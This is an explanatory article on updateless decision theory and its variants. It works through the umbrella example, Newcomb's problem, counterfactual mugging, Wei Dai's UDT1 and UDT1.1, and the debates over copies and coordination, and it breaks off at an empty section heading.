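# How updateless decision theory and its simplified form SUDT choose a policy

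## Choosing an action after learning, and choosing a plan before it

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. The computer engineer Wei Dai published it in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, and he and other contributors have reworked it since. On the usual view, an agent learns what it can and then takes the act that looks best given everything it now believes. An agent that follows UDT instead looks for the plan that was best before it had learned anything, and carries out the part that applies. In February 2014 Benja Fallenstein, another LessWrong contributor, published Simple Updateless Decision Theory (SUDT), a small version in which one lists every possibility and every plan and computes the answer exactly.

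For most everyday choices, the two procedures lead to the same act. They can lead to different acts when something in the world responds to what the agent would do in circumstances that never arise, and much of the dispute over UDT is about such cases.

### An umbrella and a forecast

Both procedures rely on expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10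 = 4, so she takes it.

The walker will now hear a forecast in the morning, either "rain" or "dry", which is usually but not always right. The evening before, she gives probability 0.5 to hearing "rain" and getting rain, 0.1 to hearing "rain" and getting a dry day, 0.1 to hearing "dry" and getting rain, and 0.3 to hearing "dry" and getting a dry day. Each of these four combinations is a possible world, a complete way things might be apart from what she chooses. The four numbers are her prior, the probabilities she holds before observing anything.

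Suppose she waits for the forecast and then decides. She updates by replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on the forecast. After "rain", the chance of rain is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, so leaving the umbrella is worth only about 1.7 and she takes it. After "dry", the chance of rain is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so leaving the umbrella is worth 7.5 and she leaves it.

Suppose instead that she makes her whole plan the evening before. She will choose in one of two situations, where a situation is all the information an agent has when it must choose, including its memories. A policy assigns an act to every situation. With two situations and two acts, there are four policies, and she can rate each one using only the prior.

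| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella whatever the forecast | 5 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 4 |
| Take it on "rain", leave it on "dry" | 6 |
| Leave it on "rain", take it on "dry" | 3 |

The best policy tells her to do exactly what she would have done by waiting and updating. This is no accident of the numbers. Write π for a policy, s for a situation and π(s) for the act that the policy assigns there. In a case like this one, the value of the policy splits into one term for each situation:

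EU(π) = sum over s of P(s) × EU(π(s), given s)

For the third policy the sum is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 6. Each term depends only on the act for its own situation, so she can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. The weight P(s) does not affect which act maximises the term, so she chooses the same act as she would if she updated first and then chose. This argument assumes that what happens to her on a "dry" morning does not depend on what she would have done on a "rain" morning.

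Two well-known results support this harmony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes both. Peter Hammond argued that only an agent who maximises expected utility and updates in the standard way can plan on following whichever path through a series of choices she judges best at the start. Brian Skyrms showed that an agent who plans to learn by any other rule will, in some specially built series of choices, pick a strategy that is sure to leave her worse off than another available one. In the decision trees that such arguments use, the outcome at the end of a path depends only on the steps along that path.

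### Newcomb's problem

The usual counterexamples to this involve predictors. The oldest contains a choice and a prediction of that choice, but no forecast. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

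The two leading theories of choice disagree here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what it is evidence for. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is inside. With dollars standing in for utilities, that act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it causes, and the agent can no longer change what is in the box. If x is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth x × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever x is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

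In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT prefers one choice before the prediction and another after it. Before the prediction, she will sign a binding contract to take only one box, because signing causes the predictor to fill that box. Without the contract, she takes both boxes after the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of CDT can reply that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though the act itself is irrational, and that Newcomb's problem happens to reward irrationality. A follower of EDT doesn't need this defence, because she prefers to take one box both before and after the prediction.

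### Nesov's counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009, describes a case that poses a problem for both theories. An agent meets Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies. Omega tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it is therefore asking her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would pay the $100 on tails. The payment will have no other effect. Nesov adds that she will never see Omega again, and that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel universes, so she should take no comfort from them.

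The agent has a choice only when Omega asks for the money, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the agent learns that the coin fell tails, she assigns tails a probability of 1, so paying costs her $100 and refusing costs nothing.

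Judged in advance, paying can be the better policy even if the coin is biased or Omega sometimes makes mistakes. With these sums of money and a perfect Omega, paying has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of heads is above 1 in 101. If the coin is fair and Omega is equally likely to misjudge payers and refusers, paying is better as long as Omega's accuracy is above 50.5%.

As in the umbrella example, the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each thing the agent might have found. But here her action on tails affects both terms, because Omega's payment on heads depends on it. An agent who considers only the tails term saves $100 on tails but forfeits $10,000 on heads.

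Such links do not require a superhuman predictor. LessWrong's page on UDT gives the example of Alice, who warns Bob that she will beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so a follower of CDT would not carry it out. But Bob would not have stolen from someone he expected to follow through. Because what Alice would do after a theft affects whether Bob steals, following through can be the better policy, provided that he seldom steals from people who would do so.

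### Dynamic inconsistency

On the standard reading, agents that follow CDT and agents that follow EDT both refuse to pay Omega. The CDT agent refuses because paying would only cause it to lose $100. The EDT agent refuses because it already knows how the coin fell, so paying can't be good news about anything. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the EDT agent takes only the one box because that box is still shut, and taking it alone is good news about its contents.

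Both would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough. This is dynamic inconsistency, which means that an agent given the chance to commit early strictly prefers a different choice from the one she would make in the moment. How early she must be asked depends on the theory. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a copy of her. A CDT agent will commit only before the scan, since only then does her commitment cause what the copy does. An EDT agent will commit at any time until she learns how the coin fell, on the usual assumption that she considers her decision and the copy's to be correlated. A LessWrong footnote adds an exception to the refusals, which is that an agent who thinks she may be the copy inside Omega's simulation can have reason to pay under either theory.

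More familiar cases of dynamic inconsistency come from shifting desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a saver who always means to save for retirement but each time prefers one more small indulgence. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song will change what he wants. Nesov's agent wants money equally throughout, and only her beliefs change, by the textbook rule, so her inconsistency can't be blamed on a defect in her preferences, as it might be in the other cases.

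In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz lists conditions under which one might expect an agent to be able to carry out the best plan rationally, step by step. Her basic desires stay fixed, she updates by conditional probability and knows it, and she knows that she will choose rationally at each point. The mugging seems to meet all of these conditions. Schwarz discusses a different puzzle, and he doubts that a mismatch between plan and steps has to count against a theory. He argues that an agent controls only what she does now and should treat her own future acts like those of another person. His argument doesn't settle whether she ought to pay Omega, but it explains why someone might accept the inconsistency and think it doesn't need fixing.

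The agent could secure the better policy by committing to it before the coin toss. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses to pay Omega. Refusing then costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so she pays under either theory. In his story, though, she first hears of the game after the toss, when no contract can help, so whether she pays depends on how she makes decisions.

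### Philosophers who put the plan first

The idea of judging plans or dispositions before single acts is older than Nesov's post. Philosophers often tested it on the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers a person $1 million for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will cause a day of painful illness. The money arrives in the morning, and by then there seems to be no reason left to drink. Anyone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention.

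David Gauthier held that a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns, even when this requires an act that doesn't serve them best. On his view, someone who did well to plan to drink the toxin should drink it. Edward McClennen defended the same verdict with his theory of resolute choice, on which an agent sticks to the strategy she judged best at the beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers find drinking the toxin absurd and count the verdict against both Gauthier and McClennen. The mugging requires more than the toxin puzzle does, because a resolute agent keeps to a plan she actually made, and Nesov's agent never had the chance to make one.

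In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher argued that an act can be worth doing for the sake of something it does not cause. In 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a rule devised by Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley, under which an agent plans all her future decisions to maximise her current expected utility and then sticks to the plan. Von Korff also had a story about a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day, and a commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* recognised it as the same problem as Nesov's. In Christopher Meacham's 2010 theory, the agent acts as she would have bound herself to act at the outset, given the probabilities she held then. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* quotes a description of Meacham's theory as similar to Dai's, which appeared in 2009.

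## The first version, 2009: one choice made in every copy at once

Wei Dai approached the question as a programmer writing the agent's code. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the agent is an algorithm called S. It receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and perceptions, and must return an output Y, its decision. In the umbrella example, this input was called a situation. S can't find the answer by running S, because the task is to work out what S should be. Dai now calls this version UDT1 because he published a correction six months later.

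Dai starts by asking what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of another string Z. Some consequences are easy to trace. If a program runs S on X as a subroutine, it receives Y and continues from there. Dai also treats the physical universe as an enormous program that contains S. An agent that doesn't know which universe it lives in has a list of candidate programs, P1, P2 and so on, each a possible world. The agent prefers some ways for these programs to run over others, and it returns the output that makes them run in the way it most prefers.

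On this account, the consequences of a choice need not come after it. If a predictor ran S on X yesterday, the result of that run and today's act both depend on what S(X) is.

### The formula and its placeholder

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the algorithm out in full. An execution history is a complete record of what a program does as it runs. Let E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ hold one history for each program, and let U(E) be the utility of that whole combination. The value of returning Y on input X is then

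EU_X(Y) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and the agent returns the Y with the highest value. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1.

The prior seems to have vanished from this formula, but it is inside U. As Dai points out, an agent's wishes about one world may not depend on what happens in another. In that case, its preferences come down to a weight p for each program and a utility u for each way that program might run, and the formula becomes

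EU_X(Y) = sum over i of p_i × (expected value of u_i(E_i) if S(X) = Y)

The weights p_i are the agent's prior, and it never changes them, whatever X turns out to be.

M stands for "mathematical intuition". A program and its starting data determine everything that will happen when it runs, so a perfect reasoner could deduce each history without M. Real agents don't know all the logical consequences of what they know. Dai was aware of this problem by April 2002, when he recommended the economist Barton Lipman's work on such agents in a message titled *decision theory papers*. In 2009, he still had no theory of how these agents should form beliefs about mathematics, so he assumed a subroutine that somehow supplies them. He called even the rule of maximising expected utility over such beliefs a "temporary placeholder". McAllister adds that the formalism doesn't specify how much of the programs'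 code M can inspect. Later writers tried to replace M with proofs.

M also determines whether the theory is closer to CDT or EDT. The formula uses the probability of each history if S(X) = Y, whether or not the output causes that history. LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory* therefore describes UDT as evaluating consequences as EDT does.

### The mugging as a program

Dai rewrote Nesov's counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code. In his version, Omega asks for the money on heads instead of tails. The agent starts with a balance of $100. If the coin is "heads", the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin is "tails", the program runs Omega_Predict, which forecasts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "give $100". With a perfect forecast, the balances are as follows.

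| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

So S pays. It has received the input "heads" but still gives the tails world a weight of 0.5, because the outcome there depends on S("heads") through Omega_Predict.

The result depends on what M assigns to Omega_Predict, and Dai omits that function's code. Let q be the probability that the function forecasts payment if S pays, and r the probability that it forecasts payment if S refuses. Paying has a higher expected value than refusing by 5,000 × (q − r) − 50 dollars, so S pays whenever q exceeds r by more than one percentage point. If the forecast doesn't depend on S's choice, q equals r and S keeps its $100.

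In the comments on the post, Dai credited Nesov with solving the mugging without updating, and claimed credit only for restating the solution in a form that is easier to understand.

### Learning from an urn without updating

A commenter under *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a LessWrong post, worried that an agent that never revises its prior might be unable to learn. The commenter gave the example of a gambler in a casino, who surely wants to take account of the cards she has been dealt. Dai had already answered this objection with an example involving an urn.

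The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. It then scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came out, so a correct prediction made with certainty scores 0 and a prediction of 0.5 always scores −1. Its input is the list of colours drawn so far, and it wants the highest average total score.

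The possible worlds here are the orders in which the balls can come out. Ignoring which red ball is which, there are 252 colour sequences, all equally likely. Suppose that the first ball is red. S receives the input "red" in 126 of the 252 sequences, and what it returns on that input has no effect on its score in the other 126. Those contribute the same amount to every option, so S can ignore them. Of the 126 that remain, 56 have a red ball second and 70 have a white one. S therefore looks for the probability p that maximises

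56 × log p + 70 × log(1 − p)

The maximum is at p = 56/126, or 4/9. A Bayesian would give the same answer, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. But S never set the probability of the excluded sequences to zero or rescaled the rest.

In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then white three times. The agent's predicted probabilities of red for the first seven draws are 0.5, 0.44, 0.375, 0.43, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Only white balls are left after that, so it predicts 0 and loses nothing more. Its total score is −7.977, or −log₂ 252. The rule gives the same total for any order of the balls, whereas an agent that always predicted 0.5 would score −10.

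In both the urn and the mugging, a world matters to a choice only if something in it depends on S(X). Otherwise it adds the same amount whatever the agent chooses. In the urn, the worlds that matter are exactly those that fit what the agent has seen, so the procedure gives the same answer as updating. In the mugging, the tails world doesn't fit what the agent has seen, but it still matters because the predictor's forecast depends on S("heads"). Another commenter answered the casino worry similarly, saying that an agent that follows UDT does use its evidence, but uses it to identify what its decision affects.

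### Choosing for every copy

The choice of S's output can affect a predictor that doesn't run S. Dai considers a program that runs a different subroutine, S′, whose code may look nothing like that of S but which always returns the same output for the same input. Choosing what S returns for an input therefore also determines what S′ returns for that input, in any program that runs it.

The match can also be partial. Suppose that S′ returns only the first digit of what S returns. If S is choosing between 10 and 11, its choice makes no difference to a program that runs S′, but a choice between 10 and 00 does. Or S′ may agree with S on only some inputs, and then S's choice on X determines what S′ returns only if X is one of them.

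In Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, the world program calls the agent's decision program, S, twice, once inside the simulation and once when the agent stands in front of the boxes. If S returns "one box", it does so in both calls, and the agent receives $1,000,000. If S returns "both boxes", the agent receives $1,000.

No version of S can take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, although that plan might seem better. X contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, so any clue about which call it is answering would be part of X. Both calls have the same X, and a fixed algorithm returns the same output for the same input, so S makes the same choice in both.

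*Another attempt to explain UDT* expresses this in the sentence "You're all your copies at once." The post compares the simulation to the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. It recommends that she act as if there were no fact about which day it is until she finds out. This is advice about how to act, so there can still be such a fact. UDT1 does not use self-locating beliefs, such as a probability of 0.5 that this is Monday or that this is the simulation.

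In the mugging, the copy is whatever computation determines whether Omega pays. It could be a full simulation of the agent being asked for money, or any other process that provably gives the same answer. The agent's counterpart who collects $10,000 when the coin falls the other way is easily mistaken for the copy, but that counterpart has seen a different coin result and so has a different input.

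AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, uses diagrams of games to make the equivalence explicit. He argues that when a predictor's move depends on the player's strategy, one can replace the predictor with a second appearance of the player, who has the same information as in the first, without changing the choice problem. A commenter under Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) reached a similar view from engineering. Two robot arms can share one controller, or each can have its own controller in an identical state. In either case, an engineer would use a single variable for the command and would see no puzzle about how one decision moves two arms.

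Philosophers can't dismiss the question so quickly. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that CDT and EDT disagree about whether agents can use the fact that identical copies decide alike.

### Two copies, two televisions and a stereo

The idea of choosing for all copies is older than the algorithm. In February 2001, in a mailing-list message titled *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai imagined an oracle that finds every instance of itself that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all of them gave it, then gives the answer with the best results. Dai suggested that a person betting on a coin could do the same without asking how probable it is that the coin landed heads. Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that the bettor would still need to know how much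 weight the heads cases carry relative to the tails cases. Mallah's point holds for the 2009 algorithm, which needs the weights p_i.

In June 2002, Dai used the idea to argue against the self-sampling assumption, that a person should reason as if she were a random sample from all observers. In *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, four copies of one person, A1, A2, B1 and B2, each see a digit and guess the millionth binary digit of pi. The A copies see the true digit and the B copies see the wrong one. A correct guess earns a very pleasant experience, or a slightly less pleasant one for A2. If everyone guesses the digit shown, A1 and A2 are right and have different experiences. If everyone guesses the opposite, B1 and B2 are right and both have the better experience. A person reasoning as a random sample would always guess the opposite digit, because the average experience is better. Dai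 objected that someone might prefer variety. He proposed that the person treat herself as all four copies "simultaneously" and compare the two pairs of experiences.

Less than two weeks later, in July, he retracted the charge against the assumption. He wrote in *SSA and game theory* that he had misapplied it by leaving out game theory, which is needed when several deciders affect one another. He explained this with a simpler puzzle about two copies, A and B, who must each pick option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. The prizes go to the person they were copied from. She wins a good television if A picks 1 and a worse one if A picks 2. She also wins a stereo if B picks 1 and a good television if B picks 2.

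Dai gave no figures, but suppose the good television on its own is worth 10, the worse one 9 and the stereo 5, and the stereo adds little unless it goes with the good television.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prizes | Value together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Good television and stereo | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | Worse television and good television | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | Two good televisions | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | Worse television and stereo | 10 |

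A copy who looks only at the prize her own choice brings will prefer option 2. She is equally likely to be A or B, so option 2 is worth (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5 to her and option 1 is worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. If both copies reason in this way, they end up with 12 when they could have had 15. A copy who considers herself to be A and B at once compares 15 with 12 and picks option 1. (Dai's message twice has "option 2" at this point, but his own inequalities favour option 1.)

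In game theory, both copies picking 1 is stable, because a copy who switches to 2 alone gets either 10 or 13, an average of 11.5, which is less than she gets by staying with 1. But with these figures, both picking 2 is stable as well, because a copy who switches alone again averages 11.5 and does worse. In 2002, Dai answered that the copies can coordinate on the better of the two outcomes, beforehand or tacitly. UDT1 doesn't need coordination, because both copies receive the same input and so the algorithm never evaluates the rows in which they choose differently.

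The same message contains an argument against treating oneself as both copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners chooses to cooperate with the other or defect. In Dai's version, both get one year if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the other gets ten years. He then supposes that each prisoner has forgotten which of the two she is. Someone who considers herself both will cooperate. In 2002 he found this counterintuitive, because each prisoner cares only about her own sentence and could reduce it by defecting. The 2009 design avoids this problem. The utility function is part of S and ranges over whole histories of the worlds, so an agent that wants to spare one prisoner and an agent that wants to spare the other run different algorithms. They are not automatically copies of each other, although their choices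 might still be linked.

### When two processes count as the same computation

Two computers running identical code on identical data must give the same output, but most of the interesting cases are less clear. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output. One commenter under *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed avoiding the problem by marking in advance every place where the world uses a forecast of the agent. Dai replied that an agent can't avoid judging what other programs do and will have to use methods that are sometimes wrong. The link between two programs is therefore a matter of degree, which M has to supply.

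In the same discussion, Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then developing his own timeless decision theory, argued at length about how far such links extend. Dai imagined two people who each build an AI to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with each AI's code hidden from the other. He thought each builder should make an AI that defects, because the builders' minds are logically independent. Yudkowsky answered that Dai was applying one argument to every builder and expecting them all to reach the same conclusion, which already treats their decisions as linked. Dai then described a builder who stays unpersuaded, secretly builds an AI that defects, and beats everyone else. Neither had a way to calculate how strong the link is between two minds that merely reason alike, and Dai admitted, "This logical correlation stuff is hard to think about."

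Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more basic objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which likewise asks what would be the case if a certain function had a certain output. Mathematics fixes a function's outputs. If S returns "pay" on X, then supposing that it returns "refuse" is like supposing that 7 is even, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition. Schwarz knows of no good model for reasoning from impossible premises. UDT1 has the same problem, since M must give sensible probabilities for every Y, including those that S will never return. Schwarz also asks why the theory needs an impossible supposition, when an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses, which is false of her but possible.

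Schwarz's example of a link that extends too far is a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values his existence, so under the theory he should have children and be miserable. UDT1 might avoid this result, because the father had different memories and therefore a different input, and the algorithm chooses an output for X alone. But nothing in the formula prevents M from treating the father's choice as evidence of the same reasoning, which would lead to the same bad advice. A defender of UDT1 has to explain why the agent's choice is linked to a predictor's forecast but not to the father's choice.

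### Who writes the world program

Dai's examples start with a program that is already written, and much of the answer can depend on how someone wrote it. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who makes no mistakes, for example, one programmer could have the predictor run S, while another could have it run a separate routine, S1, and treat S1's output as a fixed fact about the world.

| What the predictor runs | Agent's payoff if S returns "one box" | Agent's payoff if S returns "both" |
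|---|---|---|
| S | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| S1, which returns "one box" | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| S1, which returns "both" | $0 | $1,000 |

Given the first program, UDT1 takes one box. Given either version of the second, it takes both, as CDT would. If S1 has the same code as S, everything that actually happens is the same in both programs. They differ only in what would have happened if S had returned something else, which followers of CDT and their opponents have disagreed about since 1969. According to this objection, UDT1 takes one box because the programmer had already settled the dispute in favour of one-boxing.

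The two programs describe the same boxes, predictor and code, but they give different advice. One reply is that the program is part of the problem, just as the English story is, so the story must leave something out if both programs fit it. But a decision theory is supposed to supply the missing part.

Dai raised a related difficulty against the commenter who wanted to mark the forecasts in advance. If formalising a problem is hard, he wrote, "you might be solving most of the problem yourself in there". He asked how an AI that met Omega in real life would know to use a model with the right marks in it. His own design lists every program the agent cares about, rather than a single convenient one, and he suggested that by default these should include all mathematical structures. The agent then works out which of them depend on S(X). This leaves M, rather than a person, to determine whether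 the predictor contains a copy, and Dai had not said how it would do so.

AlephNeil's treatment of the smoking lesion shows how much this leaves to interpretation. In that problem, a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. This looks like Newcomb's problem with the lesion in place of the predictor, but AlephNeil concludes that a follower of UDT smokes. He argues that a predictor only reads the agent's code, whereas the lesion would have to write part of it before the agent chooses, and UDT assumes that none of the code is fixed yet. UDT therefore ignores the correlation with the lesion but keeps the one with the predictor. One reader who otherwise praised the account replied that reframing the lesion to get the correct answer "seems like cheating".

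## The correction of 2010: choosing the whole mapping from inputs to outputs

In February 2010, Dai published a problem that UDT1 could not solve. Omega tells an agent that it has just copied her and given each copy a different number, either 1 or 2. Her number is 1. Each copy must pick option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing otherwise.

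Two people who could talk beforehand would easily solve this, for instance by agreeing that number 1 takes A and number 2 takes B. When readers proposed solutions of this kind, Dai replied that they had missed the point. He had given a solution himself, and was asking whether an algorithm could find one by considering only the links between its copies.

In the television puzzle of 2002, both copies had the same input, so one output determined what both did. Here the inputs are "1" and "2", and choosing S(1) doesn't determine S(2). To compare A with B on input "1", UDT1 has to use M, its mathematical intuition, to work out what S(2) would be in each case. The table gives three possible results, with the winnings of both copies added together.

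| What M expects of S(2) | Value of S(1) = A | Value of S(1) = B |
|---|---|---|
| The same as S(1) | $0 | $0 |
| The opposite of S(1) | $20 | $20 |
| A or B with equal probability, whatever S(1) is | $10 | $10 |

Dai considered the first two answers, and the third leads to the same result. A and B tie in every row, so the copy needs a rule for ties, such as taking the first option. The other copy reasons the same way and uses the same rule, so both pick A and get nothing.

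Dai had often described UDT1 as finding the best function S as a whole, but under his 2009 definition, the agent only found the best output for the input it had received. He had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best function, because the algorithm took account of the links between its copies. This was true in his earlier examples. In the mugging, only the output on "heads" affects the payoffs. In the urn, many outputs affect the total score, but each adds a separate term. But in the number game, a single payoff depends on two outputs jointly, so neither output can be evaluated without knowing the other.

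### UDT1.1

In Dai's correction, which he named UDT1.1, the agent first ignores its input and works out what would follow from each mapping from inputs to outputs that it might implement. It picks the best mapping, then looks up the output for the input it received.

McAllister states this formally. Let f be a mapping that assigns an output to every input. M now takes a whole mapping instead of one input and one output, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The value of a mapping is

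EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). The formula for EU(f) does not contain X, so the agent can find f* before any input arrives. If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

The number game has four mappings.

| Mapping | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Combined payoff |
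|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $20 |
| f4 | B | A | $20 |

M no longer has to predict the other copy's choice, because each row specifies both choices. The last two mappings tie, but both copies go through the list in the same order and choose f3. The first copy returns A, the second returns B, and each gets $10.

UDT1 can fail even when no policies tie for best. LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a game in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to choose $20 whichever way the coin lands. UDT1.1 always finds this policy, but UDT1 may choose $10, depending on its prior.

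Suppose the coin shows heads, and M gives probability p to the agent's asking for $20 on tails, whatever it does on heads. Asking for $20 is worth 20p dollars, and asking for $10 is worth 10 × (1 − p). If p is below one third, UDT1 asks for $10. If the agent has the same doubts on tails, it asks for $10 there too, so its pessimism is accurate and it gets $10 when it could have had $20.

### The size of the search

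With k possible outputs and m possible inputs, there are kᵐ mappings. The number game has 2² = 4. An agent that might face 20 yes-or-no choices has 2²⁰ mappings, or 1,048,576, whereas UDT1 compares two outputs for the one input it receives. Dai's inputs include everything the agent remembers, so there can be far more of them. Ten bits of memory allow 1,024 inputs, and with two outputs for each there are more than 10³⁰⁰ mappings.

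An agent can avoid most of this work when the value of a policy splits into separate terms, one for each input, as it did for the umbrella. Twenty independent choices between two acts then require only 40 evaluations. The full search matters when outputs for different inputs affect the same payoff, and UDT1.1 includes no quick way to identify those inputs.

Dai also sketched a version called UDT2 on a decision theory mailing list. In UDT2, M runs continuously and keeps refining its beliefs about mathematics. At intervals, the agent interrupts M and queries it, for every other program T, about what would follow if S, on input X, turned into T at that moment. The agent then runs the best T on X. One candidate amounts to letting M run for another period and querying it again. An agent that received "1" might in this way decide to become a UDT1.1 agent. Dai said he had not worked out a precise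 formulation. Nesov and McAllister both thought UDT2 was only UDT1 with its outputs restricted to instructions of the form "turn into program T".

### Could a better intuition have saved UDT1?

Dai had reasoned by symmetry that if S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, then S(1) = B must imply S(2) = A. Nesov objected that only one of the two suppositions about S(1) is true. The other is mathematically false, and the probabilities that M assigns to its consequences need not mirror those of the true one. Dai answered that something in the algorithm would then have to treat the two cases differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did.

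McAllister supplied an M that treats them differently. It makes the following predictions, with the choice on "1" written first.

| Input | If the output is A | If the output is B |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | A and B, $20 | B and B, $0 |
| "2" | A and A, $0 | A and B, $20 |

With this M, UDT1 returns A on "1" and B on "2" and wins the full $20. McAllister concluded that UDT1 agents can succeed in Dai's game, so moving to UDT1.1 isn't strictly necessary. He added that the predictions are sensible, because the second copy picks B and the first copy would get nothing by picking B as well.

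Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had decided what the copies should do and then written an M that recommends it. One could use the same method to "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the best possible choice in any problem, or that one makes the worst.

McAllister then tried to derive a winning M from conditions that don't mention winning. M had to predict with certainty what follows from each output, and the agent had to receive the payoff M predicted. If someone forced one copy to switch its output and left the other alone, the result also had to match M's prediction for that switch. He checked the possible versions of M case by case and found that only two met all the conditions. One makes the agent output A on "1" and B on "2", the other makes it do the reverse, and both win.

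McAllister's conditions guarantee only a local optimum, a policy that no change in a single situation improves. In the coin game with $10 and $20, consider an agent that asks for $10 on both heads and tails, with an M that predicts $10 if it does so and nothing if it asks for $20 on one side alone. This M meets the conditions because every prediction is certain and correct, yet the agent gets $10 rather than $20. In Dai's number game, every local optimum happens to be a best policy, but that isn't true in the coin game. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general.

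Nesov also objected that M is supposed to be a general procedure for working out consequences, so nobody gets to fill in its answers for a particular game. If the game's description gives no reason to expect A rather than B from the other copy, M's answer should be uncertain. He allowed that M might find some slight reason to favour one side, and that this could be enough to coordinate the copies.

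McAllister's example shows that the UDT1 formula permits a winning agent, but not how a programmer could build one that would also win the next game. UDT1.1 still depends on an unexplained M, but M's task is easier because the mapping being evaluated already includes what every copy would do.

### Slepnev's button games

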